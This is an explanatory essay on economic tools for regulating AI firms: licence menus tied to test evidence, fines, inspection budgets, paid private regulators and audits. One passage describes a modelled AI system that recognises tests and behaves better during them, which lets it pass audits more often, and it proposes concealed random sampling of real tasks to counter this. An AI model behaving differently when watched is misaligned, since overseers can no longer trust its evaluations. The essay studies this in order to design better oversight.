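In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022) use drug approval to illustrate the problem. A company that knows whether its drug works pays 10 million dollars to run a clinical trial. The trial leads to approval for 80 per cent of effective drugs and, by chance, 5 per cent of useless ones.

If a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of approval and an approved drug earns 100 million dollars, a company with a useless drug expects to earn 5 million from a trial that costs 10 million. It doesn't apply, so every approved drug works. If an approved drug earns 1 billion, the same company expects 50 million and applies. With 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56 per cent of approved drugs would then be useless. Lowering a useless drug's chance of approval to 0.5 per cent makes applying unprofitable again.

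In general, a test keeps bad products out if their chance of passing is at most C/R, where C is the cost of applying and R is what an approved product earns. *Hypothesis testing*, the usual statistical procedure, fixes the chance of a false pass at a conventional level such as 5 per cent, regardless of the profits. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) points out that this does not in itself discourage people who know that their drug is a placebo from applying.

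The same calculation works for the AI firm. Suppose that its system contains the dangerous flaw, that the firm knows this and can't repair it, and that a release would earn 50 million dollars. The regulator requires a test that costs the firm 4.6 million and passes 90 per cent of sound systems and 20 per cent of flawed ones. The firm expects 0.2 × 50 − 4.6 = 5.4 million dollars from applying, so it takes its chance. A fine of F million dollars for failing the test would keep it out if

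0.2 × 50 − 4.6 − 0.8 × F ≤ 0, so F ≥ 6.75.

Raising the application cost to 10 million dollars would also work, but a firm with a sound system would pay 5.4 million more, while the fine costs it about 0.7 million on average. The fine can be much smaller than the 400 million dollar penalty for harm because a firm that fails the test also loses its sales.

If the firm could repair the flaw by giving up 20 million dollars of sales, it would do so even without the fine, because it would then expect 0.9 × 30 − 4.6 = 22.4 million dollars. A test before release can therefore lead firms to improve some systems, as well as keep others off the market.

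Bates and colleagues also estimate what a placebo would be worth to a company under three simplified versions of the U.S. Food and Drug Administration's rules, assuming the final trials cost $50 million.

| Evidence required | Chance a placebo passes | Value if approval earns $1 billion (million dollars) | Value if it earns $10 billion | Value if it earns $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.06% | −49 | −44 | 13 |
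| One trial with a stronger result | 0.5% | −45 | 0 | 450 |
| One success in two trials | 4.9% | −1 | 444 | 4,900 |

The FDA's usual demand for two successful trials deters companies from testing drugs they know don't work, except for the most profitable drugs. The loosest version of the requirement is more lenient than the FDA's normal practice, but the agency did approve the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one successful trial and one unsuccessful one. The calculation leaves out lawsuits, damage to reputation and punishments for knowingly testing a useless drug. It also assumes that companies know whether their drugs work, which they seldom do.

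A strict test can keep out good products too. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing*, Hossain, Chen and Chen (2025) model a company that chooses whether to run a trial and how large to make it. Companies with effective but unprofitable drugs, such as those for rare diseases, may not apply. Companies that know their product is worse than existing ones choose the smallest trial allowed. Loosening the standard can lower a product's chance of passing, because the company may respond by running a smaller trial. Using data on three categories of drugs, Hossain and colleagues find that the conventional 5 per cent significance level fits median revenues fairly well.

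### Licences and entry fees

Singh and colleagues apply this approach to AI and ask which rules a regulator could enforce with it. Their regulator sees only evidence, written z, such as whether the model answered a test question correctly and which group of people the question concerned. It can't inspect the model's internal workings or training.

A system's evidence distribution, P, gives the probability of each possible test result. The firm knows P, but the regulator sees only a sample from it. A rule sorts evidence distributions into passing and failing. For example, it might fail every system that gives wrong answers more than 10 per cent of the time.

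The regulator charges an entry fee C and publishes a menu of licences. A licence π sets the most a firm may charge for its service given the test result, up to a market cap R, which is larger than C. The firm picks a licence before the test, and treats its value as what it will earn. The regulator wants the menu to meet two conditions:

- **Obedience:** if P fails the rule, the average of π(z) is at most C for every licence on the menu.
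- **Feasibility:** if P passes the rule, the average of π(z) is more than C for at least one licence.

A menu is obedient if a failing firm can't expect to recover its fee, so it stays out, and feasible if a passing firm can expect a profit, so it enters. Singh and colleagues call the combination a perfect market outcome, and they prove that a menu with both properties exists if and only if the set of failing distributions is closed and convex.

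### Why the failing set has to be convex

A set of distributions is convex if every random mixture of its members also belongs to it. Suppose a rule allows errors on up to 10 per cent of questions about each of two groups, A and B. One model errs on 0 per cent of A's questions and 20 per cent of B's, and another does the reverse, so both fail. A firm that tosses a coin before each question to decide which model answers will err on 10 per cent of questions about each group, so it passes. The set of failing distributions is therefore not convex, because a mixture of two of its members passes.

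No menu can enforce this rule. The average value of a licence to the switching firm is halfway between its value to a firm that always uses one model and its value to a firm that always uses the other. If neither of those firms values the licence above the fee, the switching firm doesn't either. The regulator therefore has to keep out the switching firm, which obeys the rule, or let in at least one of the firms with a lopsided model. If it keeps out the switching firm, it also has to keep out an honest firm whose single model errs on 10 per cent of questions about everyone, because the two firms produce the same distribution of evidence.

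A closed set includes its own boundary. The set of systems that break a 10 per cent error limit isn't closed, because systems that err 10.1, 10.01 and 10.001 per cent of the time all break the limit but get ever closer to one that meets it exactly. The average value of a licence changes smoothly with the error rate, so a licence that is unprofitable at every rate above 10 per cent can't be profitable at exactly 10 per cent. The regulator can avoid this problem by failing only systems that err at least 10.1 per cent of the time, but the switching firm still passes.

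The proof in the other direction uses a standard geometrical result. If the failing set is closed and convex, then for any passing system there is a way of scoring test results that gives that system a higher average score than every failing system. The regulator rescales the scores so that the best failing systems average exactly C and no score falls below zero or above R, which leaves the passing system with an average above C. A menu with one such licence for every possible passing system meets both conditions.

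The theorem covers only licences that depend on a single draw from the evidence distribution, so a regulator can sometimes avoid the obstacle by drawing more than once. Suppose the regulator asks two questions about each group, and the system answers each one independently. A system that errs on 10 per cent of questions about both groups gets both questions about the same group wrong in about 2 per cent of tests, while each lopsided system does so in 4 per cent. If the fee is 5 million dollars, a licence that pays 5.2 million unless this happens is worth an average of 5.10 million to the even system and 4.99 million to the lopsided ones, so only the even system enters.

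A menu of licences based on pairs of answers could in principle enforce the whole rule, but the margins would be small. A firm could also defeat the menu by making its system coordinate its answers so that two errors never fell on the same group. The obstacle is therefore more serious if firms can link their answers across questions.

### What a checklist costs

A checklist fails a system that misses any one of its requirements. The failing set for a single requirement, such as a limit on the average error rate, may well be convex. The checklist's failing set is the union of these sets, which usually isn't convex. Singh and colleagues find the same defect in rules about the accuracy of the worst-served group. A rule that lets firms choose which of several requirements to meet fails only firms that miss all of them, so its failing set is convex if each requirement's failing set is.

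The regulator can make the failing set convex by widening it to include every mixture of failing systems. All the bad systems still fail, but so do some good ones. Under the 10 per cent rule, a system with no errors about group A and slightly more than 10 per cent about group B fails, and so does a system with those rates reversed. Mixtures of the two have error rates that add up to slightly more than 10 per cent, so the widened rule fails any system whose two error rates add up to more than 10 per cent. If half of the questions concern each group, this limits the average error rate to 5 per cent.

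Singh and colleagues also suggest replacing the rule with one that is already convex, such as a limit on the average error rate across groups. The table compares the options.

| Errors about group A | Errors about group B | Original rule (10% each) | Widened rule (5% average) | Substitute (10% average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | passes | passes | passes |
| 8% | 8% | passes | fails | passes |
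| 0% | 15% | fails | fails | passes |
| 12% | 12% | fails | fails | fails |

The widened rule excludes half the combinations of error rates that the original allowed. The substitute admits systems that serve one group badly, which the original rule was meant to prevent.

Requirements for particular groups also need more testing. In *Conformance as a Distribution*, deVadoss (2026) calculates how easily an overall test can miss a small group. Suppose a system fails on 15 per cent of tasks for 1 per cent of its users and on 2 per cent for everyone else, and the limit is 5 per cent. The system would pass a test of 400 tasks sampled from all users 85 per cent of the time. Checking the small group properly takes 312 of its own tasks, so a regulator sampling all users in proportion would need 31,200 tasks. Sampling the group directly would take far fewer tasks, if the regulator can identify which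 tasks are the group's.

### Turning a statistical test into a licence

Under an ordinary pass-or-fail test, a firm that passes gets a licence worth R and a firm that fails gets nothing. If applying costs C, only firms with good systems will apply when bad systems pass with a probability of at most C/R and good systems with a probability above C/R. Singh and colleagues simulate a test with C/R at 15 per cent. When bad systems pass more than 15 per cent of the time, every firm with a bad system applies. When the test is so strict that even good systems pass less than 15 per cent of the time, nobody applies.

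The regulator may not know how much a firm would earn from its product (R). Bates and colleagues show that the regulator doesn't need to know this if it offers every licence that would leave a firm with a bad product no expected profit. Each of these licences pays the fee C multiplied by an e-value, a statistic that is never negative and averages at most 1 when the product is bad. A firm with a good product will choose the licence that pays R when the evidence is strong enough and nothing otherwise, which has a false-pass rate of exactly C/R. A firm that would earn five times its fee chooses a test with a 20 per cent false-pass rate, and one that would earn 50 times its fee chooses 2 per cent, so more profitable products face stricter tests.

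Bates and colleagues prove that only these menus protect the regulator in the worst case, when it doesn't know how many products are bad. A regulator that knows bad products are rare might do better by tolerating a few.

A licence can also grow with the evidence, like a gambler's winnings. For rules that limit an average, Singh and colleagues use

π = min{ C · ∏ [1 + λ · (h(zᵢ) − τ)], R }.

Here h(zᵢ) is the score on test item i, τ is the average score the rule requires firms to exceed, and ∏ means the brackets for all the items are multiplied together. The firm chooses λ, the size of its bet. Suppose a system must handle more than 90 per cent of test prompts safely, a safe answer scores 1 and an unsafe one 0, and the firm sets λ at 0.5. Each safe answer multiplies the licence by 1.05 and each unsafe one by 0.55. For a system that is safe exactly 90 per cent of the time, these average 1,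 so the firm can't expect to gain.

If the fee is 4.6 million dollars, a system that gives 98 safe answers out of 100 would earn a licence of about 166 million, which the cap cuts to 50 million. A system that is safe 85 per cent of the time would earn less than 0.4 million on average. With too few questions, a good system may not recover its fee on average, particularly if the cap is low. Singh and colleagues prove only that some number of questions is enough.

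A firm that controls when testing ends could stop at a lucky moment. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, design contracts under which no stopping rule is profitable for a bad product. They measure evidence as a running bet which, if the product is bad, has at most a 1 in 10 chance of ever reaching ten times its starting value and at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 times. The AI regulator could release 20 million dollars of licence at the tenfold mark and another 30 million at the twentyfold mark. A firm with a bad system would then expect to earn at most 20/10 + 30/20 = 3.5 million, less than its fee of 4.6 million. Such a contract would suit a regulator that monitors a system in use and widens its permission gradually. The paper leaves out the cost of each further round of testing, which would discourage good firms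 as well as bad ones.

### Three small experiments

Singh and colleagues tested their theory on simulated firms and one image dataset. In the simplest experiment, a regulator bans three probability distributions over three possible results. Each gives two of the results a probability of 35 per cent and the third 30 per cent. A firm that switches evenly between them produces each result a third of the time, which matches none of the banned distributions. The firm got a licence from a regulator that checked only for those three, but not from one that also banned every mixture of them. This counts as evasion only if the regulator objects to a system that produces each result equally often.

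The image experiment used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds. In the training images, 95 per cent of waterbirds appear over water, so a model can score well by using the background instead of the bird. The regulator's failing set contained every mixture of an ordinarily trained model and random guessing. With a fee of 15 and a cap of 250, a model trained to do well on the hardest groups of images reached the cap, while the ordinarily trained model never earned back its fee.

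This shows that the method works when the regulator knows what a bad model looks like. The regulator built its failing set around an ordinarily trained model, the same type it later refused. A model with a different fault could fall outside that set and count as compliant.

The fairness experiment limited the difference between two groups' rates of favourable decisions to 60 percentage points. The regulator couldn't observe that difference directly, so it compared random pairs of decisions, one from each group, and counted how often they differed. With rates of 10 and 60 per cent, the gap is 50 points but the decisions differ 58 per cent of the time, which leaves the firm almost no margin below the limit. Firms with a gap of 50 points met the rule but stayed out, and firms began to enter at 45 points.

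### Reading the licence as a penalty

Singh and colleagues say in a footnote that the licence can also represent a penalty contract, in which the firm starts with a credit C and R is the largest penalty. A failing firm stays out if its average penalty is at least C under every contract on the menu.

The AI firm's numbers fit this reading. Without any penalty, the firm would make 50 − 4.6 = 45.4 million dollars from selling its system, which is its credit. Failing the test costs it the 50 million in sales and a 6.75 million fine. A flawed system fails 80 per cent of the time, so the average penalty is 0.8 × 56.75 = 45.4 million, which uses up the credit exactly.

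The convexity condition also applies to penalties, because a firm that switches between models faces an average penalty that lies between the penalties for those models. Raising fines therefore doesn't help a regulator enforce a checklist if it has only single test results.

The two versions affect firms with few assets differently. Withholding a licence, like refusing approval, works even on a firm that couldn't pay a $56.75 million penalty, but the entry fee may keep out small firms with good systems. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that shifting the burden of proof to firms may strengthen large incumbents.

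### Penalising false declarations

A test result also depends on what the firm tells the regulator about how people use its system. Suppose a system fails on 2 per cent of office tasks and 10 per cent of medical ones, and its users give it equal numbers of each. Its true failure rate is 6 per cent, above a limit of 5 per cent. If the firm declares that people use it only for office work and the auditor chooses 400 test tasks accordingly, the system passes about 89 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent if the declaration is honest.

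deVadoss proposes comparing the declaration with the system's actual use and charging a penalty that grows with the difference. If q̂ⱼ is the declared share of use j and qⱼ is the true share, the average penalty is

λ · [ Σ (q̂ⱼ − qⱼ)² + 1 − Σ qⱼ² ].

The weight λ (unrelated to the bet λ above) scales the penalty. Only the first sum depends on what the firm declares, and it is smallest when the declaration is true. In the example, claiming that all the work is office work raises the average penalty by λ · (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5 · λ. The firm no longer gains from this false claim once λ exceeds about 1.8 times the value of the certificate.

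No finite weight λ makes every firm completely honest, because the gain from a small lie is proportional to its size, while the penalty is proportional to its square. A small enough lie therefore still benefits the firm. deVadoss instead proves a limit on how much extra failure a false declaration can hide, and the limit shrinks as λ grows.

deVadoss simulated 500 systems with eight uses each and failure rates of 1 to 12 per cent on each use. The firms chose the declarations that had the highest payoff. The table gives the penalty weight as a multiple of the certificate's value. The last column covers only the 421 systems whose true failure rate exceeded the 5 per cent limit.

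| Penalty weight | Firms that declare honestly | Average share of use misdeclared | Systems over the limit that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4% | 62.2% | 45.7% |
| 1 | 38.0% | 33.0% | 34.2% |
| 2 | 62.2% | 14.6% | 15.0% |
| 5 | 81.8% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 87.6% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
| 20 | 91.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% |

At a weight of 10, about one firm in eight still shades its declaration, but false declarations no longer let through noticeably more systems than the 0.2 per cent that would pass if every firm were honest.

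Firms in the model can't decline to apply, which matters because honest firms pay the penalty too. The part of the penalty that doesn't depend on the declaration, 1 − Σ qⱼ², averages about 0.78 in the simulated systems. At a weight of 10, an honest firm would therefore pay nearly eight times what its certificate is worth, and would do better not to apply. The regulator could calculate this part from the system's actual use and refund it without affecting the incentive to be honest. It must observe that use anyway, and deVadoss suggests collecting this data from cloud platforms and app stores.

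### Systems tuned to the test

Drug trials are harder to game than AI tests because a company can train an AI system on questions like those in the test but can't train a pill to do well in a trial. Bates and colleagues state that their model has no hidden action that affects the outcome. The models of Hossain and colleagues and of Chugg and colleagues let the firm decide how much data to gather or when to stop, but the data still reflect the product's true quality.

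Singh and colleagues consider one form of gaming, switching between models. Otherwise they represent a system only by the distribution of evidence it produces, so a system tuned to score well on the test counts as compliant even if it behaves badly elsewhere. They list overfitting to benchmarks among the problems their theory doesn't solve.

deVadoss models a system that recognises when it is under test and then behaves better. Its true failure rate is 6 per cent, but it fails 60 per cent less often on tasks that it recognises as tests. If it recognises none of them, it passes a test with a 5 per cent limit 0.2 per cent of the time. If it recognises half, it passes 9 per cent of the time, and if it recognises all of them, 74 per cent.

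The proposed remedy is to test the system on its real work. The auditor picks a random sample of tasks in advance and publishes a coded record of the choice, which nobody can read or alter until the auditor reveals it. The system can't tell which tasks will count, so its chance of passing stays at 0.2 per cent. Someone independent of the firm must then judge the answers without alerting the system. This method comes too late for harms that a regulator must prevent before release, and deVadoss has tried it only in simulations that involved no real AI system.

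In other models, those being audited adapt their gaming to the audit. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) studies scoring rules, such as a lender's, that people can game by faking some of the features the rule uses. The auditor chooses how often to check each feature and how heavily to penalise a fake, and people respond to the product of the two. Even the best audit policy may leave some faking. In *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026), an auditor adds random noise to its published statistics to protect the people in the data. The developer can then shift its system's failures towards the categories the audit reveals least about.

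If tuning the AI firm's flawed system to the test raised its chance of passing from 20 to 60 per cent at little cost, the smallest fine that kept the firm out would rise from 6.75 to 63.5 million dollars. If tuning raised the chance to 90 per cent, the same as for a sound system, no fine based on the result could keep out flawed systems without also keeping out sound ones. The 400 million dollar penalty for harm would still deter a firm that could pay it, because tuning doesn't remove the flaw.

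## Inspection budgets and the inspectors' own incentives

A regulator with more firms than inspectors has a fixed number of inspections to divide among the firms, so it cannot freely choose q, the probability of inspection. It also relies on inspectors who have their own costs and may be paid by the firms they inspect.

### Spreading inspections thin

Suppose a regulator can afford 20 inspections a year for 1,000 releases like the AI firm's, and can fine a firm at most 180 million dollars. If every firm that falls short owes the maximum, a firm does its 4.6 million dollars of testing only when its chance of inspection is at least 2.6 per cent. If the regulator picks 20 of the 1,000 firms at random, the chance is 2 per cent and no firm tests. If it announces that it will pick them from a list of 782 firms, those firms test and the other 218 don't. The list has to be public, because firms that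 didn't know whether they were on it would all assume a 2 per cent chance.

The sliding fine, which rises with the expected harm, calls for the opposite policy, because even a small chance of inspection produces some testing.

| Type of fine | Average cost per release if all firms face a 2% chance (million dollars) | Average cost if the regulator concentrates its inspections (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
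| Flat fine of 180 million | 20.0 | 9.5 (782 firms at 2.6%) |
| Sliding fine of up to 180 million | 11.4 | 17.3 (200 firms at 10%) |

Testing and expected harm together cost 6.6 million dollars at the first-best. The flat fine does better here if the regulator knows how many firms it can cover. If the regulator overestimates that number even slightly, every firm on the list stops testing.

When firms differ, the regulator gets the most from its budget by prioritizing those with the highest social gain per inspection. The table assumes that each firm faces a flat fine equal to the most it can pay, and no penalty for harm.

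| Firm | Most it can pay (million dollars) | Chance of inspection needed | Social gain if it complies (million dollars) | Gain per inspection (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large firm | 460 | 1% | 13.4 | 1,340 |
| System twice as dangerous | 46 | 13% | 32.0 | 246 |
| Original firm | 46 | 10% | 13.4 | 134 |
| Small firm | 20 | 23% | 13.4 | 58 |

The regulator works down the list until it runs out of inspections. The small firm comes last, even though its system is as dangerous as the large firm's, because it cannot pay the fine and enforcing the requirement on it therefore takes 23 times as many inspections. A regulator that can refuse approval may do better to use that power on small firms and random inspections on the rest.

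### Higher pay and fewer inspections

In *Contract Design With Safety Inspections*, Fallah and Jordan (2023) ask when a principal can inspect less by paying the agent more. The agent privately chooses how much effort to put into the service it was hired for and whether to spend an extra amount k on safety measures. If it skips them, a harmful side effect appears with probability a, in which case the principal pays nothing. The principal can also inspect, with probability q, before the result is known. An inspection shows whether the agent took the safety measures but not how hard it worked. An agent that fails the inspection also goes unpaid, and there are no fines.

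The contract is linear, which means that the agent receives a fixed share of whatever its work earns the principal. Let P be the agent's average payment. If only one level of effort is open to the agent, it takes the safety measures when

P · [1 − (1 − q)(1 − a)] ≥ k.

The term in square brackets is the chance that an unsafe agent loses its pay. If side effects never appear, a is zero and the condition becomes q · P ≥ k, which is the minimum-fine formula with lost pay in place of the fine.

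Suppose a government agency commissions an AI system that is worth 50 million dollars to it. Testing the system for safety costs the firm 4.6 million. If the firm skips the tests, there is a 5 per cent chance that the system causes a harm that investigators trace to the firm. Without inspections, even a payment of the full 50 million would not give the firm enough reason to test, since it would lose only 2.5 million on average by skipping the tests. Fallah and Jordan prove that no linear contract secures safety without inspection if the chance of a traced harm is less than the cost of testing divided by the most the agent's work can earn the principal.

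| Payment to the firm (million dollars) | Chance of inspection needed |
|---|---|
| 14.6 | 28% |
| 20 | 19% |
| 30 | 11% |
| 50 | 4% |

The lowest payment in the table just covers the firm's costs. Raising it to 20 million dollars saves about nine inspections per hundred contracts but costs the agency an extra 5.4 million per contract. In this example, an inspection would have to cost more than 44 million for the agency to gain by paying anything above the minimum. Paying the firm more therefore makes more sense when the agency can't find enough qualified inspectors than when inspectors are merely expensive.

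Fallah and Jordan prove that the best contract pays more and inspects less as inspections become more expensive. If safety measures become more expensive for the agent, the best contract also pays more, but the chance of inspection may rise or fall. More expensive safety measures require more inspection at any given payment, but the higher payment reduces the need for inspection. In an example with six levels of effort, the larger effect alternates between the two.

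P can stand for anything a firm would lose by failing an inspection. A firm with a valuable licence to sell its system needs fewer inspections than one whose licence is worth little, so a regulator that lets an industry's profits fall close to zero will have to inspect it more often.

### Dividing the inspectors

Fallah and Jordan then consider a principal with B inspectors and many agents, so the inspection probabilities can add up to no more than B. Dividing the inspectors among the agents resembles the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of objects that fits into a bag of limited size. Their algorithm finds a division as close to the best one as the principal wants, though greater precision takes longer to compute.

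The best division of an inspection budget may treat identical agents differently. In one example, adding 10 percentage points to one agent's chance of inspection raises the principal's gain from that agent above 3, while adding 5 points leaves it below 1.3. With two such agents and 10 points to share, the principal should give all 10 to one of them. A regulator that did this would have to explain to a firm why it inspects an equally risky rival less often, and might prefer to swap the two firms' inspection rates each year.

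Once the regulator has set each firm's inspection probability, it must assign inspectors so that no two visit the same firm. Suppose two inspectors cover firms X, Y and Z, which should be visited with probabilities of 60, 80 and 60 per cent. The first inspector visits X 60 per cent of the time and Y 40 per cent. When the first goes to Y, the second goes to Z. When the first goes to X, the second visits Y two-thirds of the time and Z one-third. Each firm is then visited with its intended probability, and none is visited twice. Fallah and Jordan extend this scheme to any number of inspectors.

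They also consider agents that are identical except that half of them cost more to inspect. With enough agents and a fixed number of inspectors, the principal never inspects the expensive half. Those agents also receive higher pay, since pay alone must motivate them to act safely. Agents therefore gain by making themselves hard to inspect.

The result assumes that high pay alone would get every agent to act safely. A regulator that cannot raise a firm's earnings cannot rely on this, so the firms it doesn't inspect would stop testing. An AI firm could make itself expensive to inspect by scattering its test logs or restricting access to its model. Large fines for missing or unusable records would discourage this.

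Regulators can also use past conduct to decide which firms to inspect more often. Fallah and Jordan describe a scheme that Winston Harrington proposed in 1988, in which the regulator sorts firms into two groups, inspects one group more often, and fines its violations more heavily. Firms move between the groups according to their record. The threat of being moved to the stricter group adds to the deterrent effect of the fine, but only for firms that expect to break the rules some of the time. A firm that always complies loses nothing by being in the stricter group, unless the inspections are a burden.

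### Paying for a second opinion

A regulator could also use free evidence to decide where to inspect more closely. *Clause for Concern*, by Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues, studies a principal who receives a free but rough signal of the agent's work and can then pay for a better one. In its example, a customer buys code from an AI service and can't see whether the service used its best model or a cheap one. Compiling the code is a nearly free test. Hiring an expert to read it is slower and more expensive, but tells the customer more. An AI regulator might similarly treat a firm's own evaluation report as the free signal and a new red-teaming exercise as the paid one.

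The cost of a second opinion can use up the entire gain from the work. Suppose good work costs the agent 1 and is worth 2 to the principal, the free signal reveals nothing, and a second opinion costs 1. If the two parties trusted each other, they could share a gain of 1. Since they don't, the principal pays 1 for the work and 1 for the second opinion, which leaves no gain.

Garbuz and colleagues show that finding the best set of signals to check is computationally hard in general, but easy if the agent has few possible actions. If the agent has n possible actions, the principal never needs to check more than n − 1 kinds of signal. For example, if a firm can only do the required evaluation or skip it, the regulator needs to follow up on only one kind of report.

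Random inspection lowers the cost further. In one example, the agent can do the job properly at a cost of 1 or take either of two free shortcuts. The free signal and the second opinion can each be favorable or unfavorable.

| Agent's choice | Free signal good | Second opinion good |
|---|---|---|
| Proper work | 60% | 60% |
| Shortcut 1 | 50% | 60% |
| Shortcut 2 | 60% | 40% |

The second opinion detects only shortcut 2, and the free signal detects only shortcut 1. Suppose the principal always inspects after a good signal and pays only if the second opinion is also good. Proper work then earns the payment 36 per cent of the time and shortcut 1 earns it 30 per cent of the time. The difference is 0.06, so the payment must be at least 1 / 0.06, or about 16.7. At that payment, the principal spends an average of 6.0 on payments and 0.6 on inspections.

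The principal could instead check 62.5 per cent of good signals and pay 13.3 whenever it doesn't check or the second opinion is good. The average payment would still be 6.0, but inspections would cost only 0.375. Checking more often would waste money, since the free signal already deters shortcut 1.

The principal could bring the cost still closer to 6.0 by checking less and less often and promising larger and larger payments after a check. There is therefore no best contract, as with the regulator's ever larger fines. Garbuz and colleagues prove that a best contract does exist if the agent can never earn more after a check than without one, as in the contract that pays 13.3, or if the principal cannot commit in advance to how often it will check.

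Regulators often cannot credibly threaten to inspect, because the inspections may not be worth carrying out. Suppose a regulator treats fines as income, pays 1 million dollars for each inspection and can fine a firm 46 million for skipping its testing. If every firm complied, inspections would only lose money, so the regulator would stop inspecting and the firms would then stop testing. In equilibrium, about 2.2 per cent of firms skip testing, which makes an inspection just worth its cost (0.022 × 46 ≈ 1). The regulator inspects 10 per cent of firms, which makes testing just worth its cost to them. A legal duty to carry out a set number of inspections would remove the remaining violations, because the regulator would keep inspecting even if every firm complied.

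In an example from Garbuz and colleagues, a principal that can't commit checks 52.5 per cent of good signals, at a total cost of 6.315. Their computer experiments suggest that random checks save nothing when the agent has only two actions, though the researchers have no explanation for this.

### Private regulators as a second agent

If the regulator outsources inspections, the inspector's effort is hidden too. In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed regulatory markets for AI, in which a government sets targets, licenses private regulators and requires AI companies to buy oversight from one of them. Competition should lead the private regulators to find better ways of testing. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models the effects of different ways the government could pay these regulators.

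In the model, pairs of companies race to bring out a new AI capability. A company that skips safety measures is s times as fast, but it risks a disaster that costs it the prize. Let p be its chance of avoiding disaster. When both companies are safe, each expects half the prize. A safe company gets nothing against an unsafe one, which expects p · s against a safe rival and half of that against an unsafe one. Companies imitate whichever strategy earns more. Without regulation, when about half of them follow each strategy, safety wins if

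1/2 + 0 > p · s + (1/2) · p · s, which means p · s < 1/3.

The companies as a group would be better off safe whenever p · s < 1, where p is the chance that an unsafe company avoids disaster and s is its speed relative to a safe one. Unregulated companies choose safety only at a higher risk of disaster, and Bova and colleagues call the range between the two thresholds the dilemma zone. (They print the inequalities for both thresholds the other way round, but their payoffs and examples imply the directions used here.) If skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the group prefers safety when the risk of disaster is above 33 per cent, but unregulated companies choose it only when the risk is above 78 per cent.

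A private regulator can narrow this gap by catching unsafe companies and slowing them down. The table is calculated from the model's payoffs, with s = 1.5 and a penalty that slows a caught company to half the speed of a safe one.

| Share of unsafe companies the regulator catches | Risk of disaster above which companies choose safety |
|---|---|
| 0% | 78% |
| 30% | 65% |
| 60% | 35% |
| 90% | any risk |

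A detection rate of about 60 per cent leads companies to choose close to what is best for them collectively. At 90 per cent, they choose the safe option even when there is almost no danger, which Bova and colleagues call over-regulation.

The detection rate a regulator needs depends on the penalty. If it only slows a caught company to the speed of a safe one, it has to catch about 73 per cent of unsafe companies to produce the right choices, whereas if it bars them from the market, 45 per cent is enough. However, a ban combined with good detection deters risks worth taking. Bova and colleagues also doubt that governments could enforce a ban, since Microsoft still operates in the markets where it faced action for anti-competitive conduct. They choose the half-speed penalty as a compromise because it gives net benefits over a wider range of detection rates than the lenient one.

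### Bounties and vigilant incentives

Private regulators in the model choose whether to spend 1 on good detection tools. Those that don't spend it catch nobody, and companies can see which kind of regulator they have. A government might pay regulators only for results, with a bounty g for each unsafe company they catch. But companies that see a good regulator behave safely, so the regulator earns no bounties to cover the 1 it spent. Regulators learn not to buy the tools, so companies learn that they won't be caught, and in the dilemma zone the market ends up as unsafe as it would be without regulators.

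Bova and colleagues recommend what they call vigilant incentives. The government pays every regulator g and takes the money back if it discovers that the regulator let an unsafe company through. A good regulator whose companies behave safely now keeps g − 1, while a poor one keeps nothing. Regulators invest in good tools if

g > 1 / (1 − l²),

where l is the detection rate of a poor regulator. The rate is squared because each regulator oversees two competing companies and keeps its payment only if it catches both. If poor regulators catch nobody, g must exceed 1. If they catch half of unsafe companies, it must exceed 1.33.

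The payment can also be too large. Some companies value speed so much that they will take risks however good the regulator is. With a payment of 1.2 and a detection rate of 60 per cent, a good regulator that oversees such companies keeps its payment only 36 per cent of the time, so it loses money and stops investing. Bova and colleagues regard this as useful, since the companies as a group often want to take these risks. Once the payment exceeds about 2.8, regulators keep investing even when they oversee such companies, and they slow them down needlessly. A government that inspected the companies itself, with the same detection rate, would remove the dilemma zone completely but would cause far more needless delay.

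Bova and colleagues' concern about over-regulation depends on whose losses the model counts. In the basic version, a disaster harms only the company that causes it, so a regulator that prevents risky conduct may be stopping companies from taking sensible gambles. The AI firm's harm, by contrast, falls entirely on outsiders. When Bova and colleagues add outside harm equal to about 20 per cent of the social benefit of having new capabilities early, over-regulation matters much less, and larger payments and higher detection rates become worthwhile. These results come from a simulation of 50 companies and 50 regulators that learn by imitation.

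The recommended payment also works only if someone can find out when the regulator has missed something. Bova and colleagues accept that the government must keep its own capacity to monitor AI companies. They also expect that companies paying their regulators directly will pay more to those they think will be lenient.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat requires certain polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, whom the plant chooses and pays. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the regulator on 473 of these plants to test what happens when auditors depend on the firms they audit. They left about half under the old system as a control group and changed the rules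 for the others.

In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund, so plants could not reward lenient auditors or dismiss strict ones. Independent engineers then repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the researchers also tied the auditors' pay to how closely their readings matched the engineers'.

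Under the old system, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the standard for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but the repeated measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the reductions came mainly from the worst polluters.

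The fall in emissions is the more important finding, because more honest audits don't necessarily reduce pollution. Plants presumably expected the regulator, which had the power to close them, to act on accurate reports. The experiment doesn't show which change had the largest effect, because the same plants received randomly assigned auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together.

The AI firm's minimum fine has to be higher if auditors are dishonest. If an AI auditor reported only about 12 per cent of violations, as the old particulate auditors did, the minimum fine at a 10 per cent chance of inspection would rise from 46 million dollars to almost 390 million. Cutting false passes by 80 per cent would bring it down to about 56 million.

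### Who chooses and pays AI auditors

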